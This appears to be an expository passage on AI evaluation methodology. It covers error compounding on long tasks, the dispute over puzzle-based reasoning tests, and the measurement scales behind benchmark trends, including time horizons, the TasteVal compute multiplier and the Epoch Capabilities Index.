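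Long tasks make such gains look larger, but not much easier to detect with the same amount of testing. If an evaluator tests 1,000 single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.5% is about 1.6 standard errors. Dividing the same 1,000 steps into ten 100-step tasks turns this into a rise from 37% to 61%, but with only ten tasks the standard error is 15 points, so the gain is still about 1.6 standard errors. Unlike separate steps, long tasks can show whether accuracy stays constant as the work goes on.

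### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-sum test, accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs continued. Sinha and colleagues first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with constant step accuracy would fail that early only if that accuracy were as low as about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, even though the dictionary removed any advantage from knowing more.

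The decline could have happened because the growing conversation made each step harder or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these causes, the team replaced the model's previous answers in the history with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was equally long in every version, so any difference between versions had to come from the errors.

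Both causes mattered. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The team calls the second effect self-conditioning. Making models bigger largely fixed the problem of length, up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

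Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that rewarding success during training may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. It also notes that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models handle each turn independently. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

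Reasoning may not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems with and without a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. They report drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limited allowance for reasoning. These wrong answers were to the same question the model had to solve, whereas the errors in the running sum were in earlier steps. A model that works out each turn afresh could ignore errors in earlier steps and still be swayed by a wrong answer to the current question.

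Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words the leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, these results would imply a step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. That difference would hardly show up on an ordinary benchmark, but it corresponds to an 18-fold difference in horizon.

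### Execution tests in 2026

Panda and colleagues later tested 15 newer open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, on their lists of arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by 24 points when steps could refer up to seven results back instead of one. Under the horizon formula, a single model with 63% accuracy at 5 steps should have almost none at 95. A group average also includes strong models that still succeed at that length, so the formula can't describe these averages.

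*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a much longer chain. The model makes 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure for turning a text into a 32-character fingerprint. The tools do the arithmetic, and the model has to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. A program compares every call with the correct record, which shows exactly where a run goes wrong. With one provider, the open model gpt-oss-120b produced the right fingerprint in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, some of them aborted development runs. Counting all 105 runs would reduce the success rate to 20%.

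Success depended on keeping the model's reasoning in its context from turn to turn, as it did for OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that deleting old reasoning protects a model from its past mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running sum, the model only has to carry forward its last visible answer, whereas in MD5 it also has to track where it is in a loop of 64 rounds.

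In a second version of the test, another copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the exact tools, using the majority answer from three attempts. Most failures still came from the model that carried the numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic did not fix a run in which that model had made a mistake. The test therefore separates carrying numbers from doing arithmetic, two skills that an ordinary calculation would mix.

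A model can also fail a long task without making an error at any particular step. On the workplace tasks in *SkillHorizon*, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 78.6% of the time with a small workload but only 8.1% with one about 16 times as large, often because it stopped before making much progress. In one task that called for 81 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11, although it had used only a tenth of the tool attempts it was allowed. The horizon formula doesn't account for models that stop early, and a fall in task success alone doesn't show whether a model made a mistake or stopped early.

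### The dispute over long puzzles

Testing execution separately changed an argument about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 255 for eight. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero. The Apple team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

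Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models had the correct plan and failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. The horizon formula shows that such a failure can look abrupt even when accuracy per move stays constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.73% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 92% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25% and ten disks 6%.

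Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had already tried putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same problem size. If finding the method had been the obstacle, supplying it should have helped. But the researchers count following logical steps as part of reasoning, so they took the result as further evidence of a limit. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether failing to follow given steps is a failure of reasoning.

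Some of the evidence counts against a purely mechanical explanation. If the chance of error per move is constant, the first mistake should come at the same move on average, regardless of the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Models also failed at River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom. They failed with only three pairs, where the solution took 11 moves, too few for small errors to accumulate into a collapse.

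Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to the tests themselves. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study had marked models wrong for not finding one. Long Hanoi solutions could also exceed the models' output limits. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in preliminary trials. The Apple team has since restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and removed Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. The team replies that the collapses happened on smaller puzzles, and that programs for famous puzzles are probably in the training data.

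The objection about River Crossing was right, but output limits don't explain the Hanoi results well. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a model with a 64,000-token limit could write out the twelve-disk solution, and the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

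In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the strategy and, in one version, asked for each move separately, showing the model only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces along a line, most moves were easy but a few were very hard. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort got some moves wrong more than half the time. The hard moves were mostly different for each model.

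This breaks the formula's assumption of constant accuracy. The 15-piece puzzle takes 255 moves. A model that always fails the same move and gets the rest right has an average step accuracy of 99.6%, so the formula predicts a 37% success rate. Its success rate is zero, and taking a majority vote over repeated attempts won't help. A failure on a hard move also may not be purely one of execution, because the model has the strategy but still has to work out what it implies for an unfamiliar position.

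*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) isolates planning rather than execution. An outside program listed the valid moves in a board puzzle, so the model only had to choose among them. None of the models solved any puzzles, and in every trial GPT-5-Thinking returned to a position it had already visited. Poor execution therefore can't fully explain the failures of 2025 models. The Tower of Hanoi results are poor evidence that those models couldn't find a method, but they don't show that the models planned well in general.

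### Checking the isolation

A designer can check whether an evaluation isolates the intended skill by testing parts of the task separately, starting with those that the prompt supplies or that models should find easy. Sinha and colleagues tested looking up a number and adding two numbers as separate tasks, and models were almost perfect at both over long runs. They then gave models the numbers directly and asked only for the running total. Accuracy was much better than on the full test but still declined slowly. The main difficulty is therefore keeping the total up to date, and it gets worse when the model also has to look up the numbers.

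The longer the horizon, the closer to perfect an ingredient has to be. If a model looked up 99% of numbers correctly, its lookup errors alone would limit it to about 69 steps. That limit hardly matters when a model fails within 15 turns, but it would matter a great deal for a claimed horizon of 2,000. Even 3,000 lookups without a mistake would show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

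Format errors should be counted separately. In the running-sum test they affected about a tenth of samples for most models, too few to explain the collapse. Qwen3-8B had more because it wrote out its additions inside the tags reserved for the answer. In the study by Panda and colleagues, many failures involved missing answers, which could make execution look worse than it was. For models that showed their work, the researchers therefore checked each step against the values the model had written earlier. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on the shortest lists to 28% on the longest, so execution did get worse.

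The designer also has to check that a difficulty setting changes only one thing. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the solution but also gives the model more disks to keep track of, a problem that Panda and colleagues point out in earlier puzzle studies. Their own test may have a milder version of this problem, because repeated multiplication can produce enormous numbers, which may make the arithmetic harder as the list gets longer. The running sum is less affected, since the total is typically only a few thousand after 2,000 random additions.

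A test that isolates "planning" can still mix two skills that improve at different rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers to 1,040 questions about planning and found that two abilities explained them better than one. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it would lead to. The second is working out which situations are reachable and which ones every solution must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. The analysis fitted best when it multiplied the two chances of success, so that strength in one ability could not fully make up for weakness in the other.

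The most informative check is to compare scores on the isolated test with scores on the original task, which also requires planning. If supplying the plan raises the score, planning was holding the model back. If the score doesn't change, either planning was not the obstacle or the model failed to use the plan, and the Apple team's experiment can't fully distinguish the two. To help separate these explanations, the evaluator could ask the model to name the next step without carrying it out. The running-sum test doesn't allow a comparison with and without a supplied plan, because a random list of words contains no plan for a model to discover.

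### The isolated skill and ordinary work

Keeping a running sum is an artificial task for a model that could write a short program to compute it. In ordinary work, an agent can use tools, check its results and undo mistakes. Sinha and colleagues accept that progress on their test is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real tasks, and that task accuracy does not account for self-correction. A model could also, in principle, learn to add a whole list at once, and the single-turn test would then no longer measure a sequence of steps. The researchers therefore added a version with matrix multiplication, which theorists generally believe has no such shortcut.

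To see whether the same failure occurs elsewhere, the researchers read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. An agent might keep rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. This is some evidence that the isolated problem matters in practice. But the researchers chose the categories and judged the cases by reading them, and it is often debatable whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

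The formula transfers less well. *h1* (2025) describes a model that solved about 87% of single grade-school mathematics problems after training on them. A constant step accuracy of 87% would give 57% success on chains of four linked problems, but the model solved only 6.7% of them. Training on longer chains helped. Linking problems evidently requires something that a test of single problems doesn't measure, so someone who isolates the steps and multiplies the results back together may be far too optimistic. (Whether scores on separate skills can predict success on whole tasks is a larger question, which comes later.)

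Even the number of steps is hard to define outside a controlled test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so the length of a run partly reflects the agent's own errors. Steps also differ in importance. In the paper's running example, an agent takes 98 actions, but the only ones that matter are two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. If the other 96 actions had been correct, the agent's step accuracy would still have been 98%.

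## Following one skill from model to model

Once a test isolates a skill, an evaluator can give the test to every new model and track how the score changes. A test that ranks models correctly is enough to show which of two models is better at the skill. Measuring how fast the skill is improving also requires the gaps between scores to reflect the size of the differences in skill, and most benchmark scores don't guarantee this.

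An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 °C is the same as a rise from 20 to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which is why 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Claiming that progress in a skill has sped up requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that the skill doubles every year requires a ratio scale.

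Suppose four models come out a year apart. The first can solve every problem up to difficulty level 1, the second every problem up to level 2, and so on. One designer writes a test with 10 problems at level 1, 20 at level 2, 30 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. Another designer reverses those numbers, from 40 problems at level 1 down to 10 at level 4.

| Model | Mostly hard problems | Mostly easy problems |
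|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 40% |
| Second | 30% | 70% |
| Third | 60% | 90% |
| Fourth | 100% | 100% |

Both tests rank the models correctly. But progress seems to speed up every year on one test and slow down every year on the other, only because the designers wrote different numbers of problems at each level.

### A percentage of mixed tasks

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob argues that most plots of AI progress have this defect. The typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, scored by the fraction a model completes. The choice of tasks stretches some parts of the underlying skill and compresses others, and nobody understands the distortion well enough to undo it. Vaintrob trusts such scores for rough rankings and for milestones, such as whether any model can yet do a particular thing, but considers them poor evidence that progress is slowing, that a release was a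 major jump or that AI is halfway to some goal.

Even the ranking of two models at mathematics can depend on how many ordinary and hard problems the test contains. On FrontierMath, one Gemini 3 model seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solved about 60% and 5%. Vaintrob doubts that pooling many benchmarks would fix this, because designers tend to build similar ones, and twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

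The measures Vaintrob trusts more have natural units. Some estimate a real quantity, such as an agent's profits or how much faster people work with AI help. Others take their unit from the activity itself, as chess ratings do. Many of these measures are narrow, but a narrow measure doesn't always have a natural unit. The percentage score on an addition test, for example, depends on the mix of two-digit and ten-digit sums. The running-sum test avoids this problem because its result can be given as a number of steps. A single skill is more likely than a mixture, such as chemistry and sarcasm, to involve something countable.

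### Exams, ratings and straight lines

One reader replied to the essay that the percentage of correct answers is a natural enough scale if people already use the test to judge one another. The reader is right that exam results help to sort people into jobs, but sorting requires only an order. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that schools and employers mostly turn exam marks into passes, grades and rankings. Nobody concludes that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

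A second reader proposed Elo ratings, the system used in chess, treating each benchmark as a match between every pair of models. This does create a unit, because a given gap in rating always means the same odds of winning. The reader conceded that the method discards the size of each win. A model wins every match against its predecessor whether it leads by one point on every benchmark or by 30. Lewis has a more general objection. If a pupil's chance of outscoring a classmate rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the pupil has not necessarily learned the same amount of mathematics at each step.

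Another reply was that units may not matter for forecasting, because scores that have followed a straight line on a distorted scale may continue to do so. If they do, the line is enough to predict next year's score. The units matter when a forecaster treats the slope as the rate at which the skill itself is improving, or extends the line towards 100%, where scores must stop rising however much the models improve.

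*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, follows abilities separately using the framework behind ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. The lab took the ability profiles of 21 models, averaged the scales into ten groups and plotted the best scores in each group against release dates. Straight lines fitted well in every group except attention and scanning.

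These scales are useful for tracking because a model's score doesn't change when someone adds another model, and each level has a description, such as knowledge typical of an undergraduate. But the step from school chemistry to undergraduate chemistry may be larger or smaller than the step from undergraduate to graduate chemistry, so a straight line on that scale doesn't establish steady progress. The scale for volume of work is an exception. Most of its levels represent ten times as much human time as the level below, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in the length of tasks.

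### Tasks measured in human time

Vaintrob's main example of a natural unit is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. A model that completes most ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any day-long ones has a horizon of two hours.

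A shared unit makes it possible to compare how fast two skills are improving. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured horizons for answering questions without first writing out any reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on questions from 43 benchmarks. Human times came from existing data, small trials or, for the remaining benchmarks, estimates by a Claude model. The horizon doubled about every 373 days, compared with a reported 182 days for agentic software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The 95% interval for the 373-day estimate runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182, so the true difference could be much smaller.

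Human time has a true zero, but equal amounts of it may not represent equal amounts of skill. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it more plausible that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, which would make each doubling an equal step in difficulty. On METR's tasks, doubling the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of score. The exponential curve of horizons and the nearly straight line of percentage scores therefore show much the same results on different axes.

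The horizon also depends on whom METR times. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's codebase. Timing faster people would shorten every model's horizon, but if it shortened them all by a similar factor, the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of tasks, however, can change the doubling time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the figure for the whole period stayed at about 196. The method of analysis also matters more as fewer tasks remain that the newest models can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

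### A test of experimental judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, use hours of computing as their unit. They track how well models design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which they call experimental research taste. (Taste in the full sense includes choosing problems worth studying, and TasteVal leaves that out.)

The model under test, the Researcher, decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run and isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. Two monitoring models keep the roles apart. One rejects instructions that contain code or that leave research decisions to the Coder, and the other rejects reports that suggest what to try next.

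Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. In a published example that isn't one of the eight, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts other text. Each run may use 40 hours of processor time and last 120 hours in all. While it works, the Researcher can see its scores on one set of held-out data, but the final result comes from a set it never sees.

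The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models. The best attempt became the baseline. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, had six runs per task. The comparison slightly favours the humans, since it sets the models' average run against the best human attempt.

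The percentage agreement that Baig and colleagues report for TASTE has no comparable unit, so nobody could say how much research time a rise from 60% to 65% would save.

### The compute multiplier

A model's compute multiplier is the processor time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the experts need 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. If a later model needs 10, the multiplier is 4. Each doubling of the multiplier means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, so every doubling is an equal step by definition.

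Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. Suppose a model uses all 40 hours and ends with a score that the expert had reached after 4 hours. Its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. They combine multipliers with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and ¼ average to 1.

This comparison does not work well for models far from the experts' level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first result gets the same multiplier on that task, and a model that goes past the expert's best result gets no credit for the excess. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) and multiply the ratios. If Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts on a task and a newer model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model gets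 a multiplier of 3.

In a review of ability metrics, METR explains that such a ratio is consistent only if the model's curve of score against spending is the human curve stretched or squeezed along the spending axis. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on the score chosen for the comparison. TasteVal comes reasonably close to meeting this condition for the best models. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at various points from 10 hours upwards, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. The recent doubling time was less stable and grew longer as the runs got shorter, but it stayed within the interval for the full 40-hour runs.

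The multiplier counts only processor time, so time a model spends thinking between experiments counts only against the 120 hours. When a modified scaffold made Opus 5.0 think for longer, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18. Lewis would also object to calling a model with a multiplier of 2 twice as good a researcher, because needing half the computing is not the same as having twice the capability. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the problem by defining taste as efficiency in the use of computing, so applying their results to a broader sense of taste requires a separate argument.

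### Faster doubling after December 2025

The table gives results for some of the models, with 95% intervals for the compute multiplier. The last column gives a second measure, the final score, scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
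| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

A single exponential curve fits the multipliers poorly (*R*² of 0.82). Separate curves for two stretches of the data, with a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, fit much better (0.96). The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The date of the break is less certain than the break itself, since only 48% of the resampled datasets put it at GPT-5.2. With the two newest models excluded, 82% of resampled datasets still showed a break.

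The trend mostly reflects better use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The more efficient runs more often combined or adapted published techniques, while the less efficient ones mainly tuned a standard recipe. A model can also score well overall and still be weak at parts of the skill. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 had a higher multiplier than the experts, but it rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

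### Changing the set-up

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could have handicapped the models, since a Researcher that never sees the code may miss something important. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do everything itself on all eight tasks. It scored 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it worked alone, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval of 0.69 to 1.67.

So there is no sign that the separation hurt Opus 4.8's performance, although the interval includes a loss of about 30%. The comparison was also imperfect, because the model ran at maximum reasoning effort when working alone, while the Coder ran at a lower setting. And separation should matter least for Opus 4.8, because its Coder is another copy of itself. A model that codes badly would presumably do much worse alone, which is the reason for supplying a Coder.

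A second variant made the tasks more like ordinary research, where nobody supplies a reliable measure of progress. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function, the validation data and the scores, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly.

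The multipliers fell by half or slightly more, but with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, and their efficiency might have fallen as much. For tracking the skill across models, the gap between the models matters more than either one's multiplier. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden. These results give no reason to think the skill is growing more slowly under messier conditions, though two models are very few to judge a trend by.

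### Two growth rates from the same runs

Jaffe and Sherburn would have found no acceleration if they had reported only final scores. On that measure, the doubling time was 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months). The search for a break peaked at the same date in December 2025, but chance could have produced a peak that large (*p* = 0.12).

The two measures diverge because extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains. If an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, a model that finishes on 0.8 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. One that finishes on 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. From the first model to the third, the final score rises by a quarter while the multiplier quadruples. Similarly, in the real results, the final score rose by 13% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, from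 1.01 to 1.14, while the multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

Which rate better describes the skill's progress depends on the reader's purpose. A laboratory short of processors would want the multiplier, which shows how much computing a better Researcher saves. Someone who needs the best possible result from a fixed budget would look at the final score. A claim that experimental taste doubles every three months is incomplete unless it names the measure, even though every number comes from the same runs on the same narrow test.

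The paper also tracks a smaller skill, predicting the score of an experiment before anyone runs it. The team asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. Assuming that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, and chance variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models are now halfway between those two figures. Because the baseline and the lowest possible error are both known, "halfway" has a clear meaning here, which is seldom true of a benchmark percentage.

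### Uncertain levels and a firmer trend

Opus 5.5's interval runs from barely more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. It is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a single model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude across them. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the intervals by drawing eight tasks at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating everything for each draw.

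The trend is more certain than any one model's position because the models share much of this error. Suppose an older model scores 0.4 on one task and 4 on another, and a newer model scores 0.8 and 8. Their geometric means are about 1.3 and 2.5. If the test had contained only the first task, they would have been 0.4 and 0.8. Both levels depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but the newer model is twice as efficient either way. Similarly, if the experts happened to do badly on a task, that raises every model's score together without changing the trend's slope. Comparing models item by item on an ordinary benchmark removes shared difficulty in much the same way.

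The cancellation is only partial, since models don't improve equally on every task, and the doubling time still has an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. It also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the claim that Opus 5.5 has overtaken human experts, because that claim depends on the level. The interval for that claim is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the expert results as fixed and so leaves out the effect of chance in which experts attempted each task. That effect could be considerable, since an average of three experts attempted each task.

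### Comparison with a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Its basic formula, as Lewis gives it, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The expected score is σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its sharpness, as before. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero is arbitrary, but Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI.

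Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their multipliers against the index and found a break at GPT-5.2 there too. Before the break, each doubling of the compute multiplier corresponded to a rise of 15.7 ECI points. After it, each doubling corresponded to a rise of only 4.6 points, with an interval of 3.1 to 8.8. A ten-point rise on the index therefore corresponded to a 1.6-fold gain in experimental efficiency before the break and a 4.5-fold gain after it.

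Nobody could have seen this shift from the index alone. Dividing the points per doubling by the months per doubling shows that the index rose by roughly 13 points a year for these models before the break and 18 after it. The index therefore rose about 1.4 times as fast after the break, while experimental taste doubled nearly five times as fast. An evaluator who assumed that the skill would keep its old relationship to the index would have badly underestimated the skill. This is the best evidence so far that a narrow test can reveal a change in the rate of progress that a broad measure misses.

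It doesn't prove that experimental taste diverged from other capabilities, because the index could also have changed. The distances between scores on the index depend on the shape of the curve σ, which the benchmark data can't determine. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line with limits at each end fitted about as well as the usual S-curve (*R*² of 0.868 and 0.864). The mix of benchmarks also changes. The index started rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and suggests, but doesn't claim to have shown, that the new tests exaggerated the gains. The index is also imprecise for single models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 an interval of 146.6 to 152.6,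 which is wider than the 4.6-point increase that now corresponds to a doubling on TasteVal.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend on how quickly research taste improves with general capability. The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development, takes this rate as an input and sets it at about 8 ECI points per doubling. Changing the figure to 4.6 raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments, an assumption they didn't test.

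Splitting the general index into several skills would take less work than building a new test for each, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It estimated four abilities, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, too few to determine a single set of estimates without extra assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a family of models tends to be better than the last. That is usually true, but it builds some of the upward trend into the estimates, and the estimates for recent models with few scores depend heavily on it. The lab left the fourth ability out of its forecasts because no leading model since mid-2024 had scores on the tests that best define it.

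## Why narrow tests lose their value

A test can track a skill across models only while its scores still separate the newest models and still depend on the skill. Evaluators often assume that narrow tests fail sooner on both counts. In an online guide to evaluations, lyadalachanchu argues that models quickly run out of room to improve on a single skill and that the questions end up in training data, while complex, wide tests leak more slowly and stay useful for longer. There is some evidence that narrow tests fail sooner when developers train for them, but much less that they saturate or leak sooner. For saturation and leaks, the number of items and the spread of their difficulty seem to matter more than the number of skills.

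### Running out of room

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 100 items and its successor scores 95%. The successor makes half as many errors, which for many uses is a large improvement. But the two scores have standard errors of 3.0 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 2.2²), or 3.7 points, and the 5-point rise is only about 1.35 standard errors. A rise from 50% to 75% on the same test would also halve the errors, but it would be about 3.8 standard errors.

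An evaluator needs about 210 items for a rise in score from 90% to 95% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Halving the error rate again raises the score to 97.5%, and about 440 items are needed for that rise to be significant. The next halving, to 98.75%, requires about 900. Comparing the models item by item reduces these numbers. The calculation is the same for narrow and broad tests.

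A broad benchmark can stay useful longer than a narrow test because models reach the ceiling on some skills before others. Suppose models now score 98% on nine of the ten skills in the earlier benchmark, which has 100 items per skill, and 50% on the tenth. The total is 93% and can still rise, while a narrow test of any of the nine has almost no room left. But nearly all further improvement must come from the tenth skill, so the benchmark is now in effect a narrow test of that skill. If the score on that skill rises to 70%, its subscore increases by 2.9 standard errors of the difference and the total by only 2.2, because the other 900 items add noise but almost no signal.

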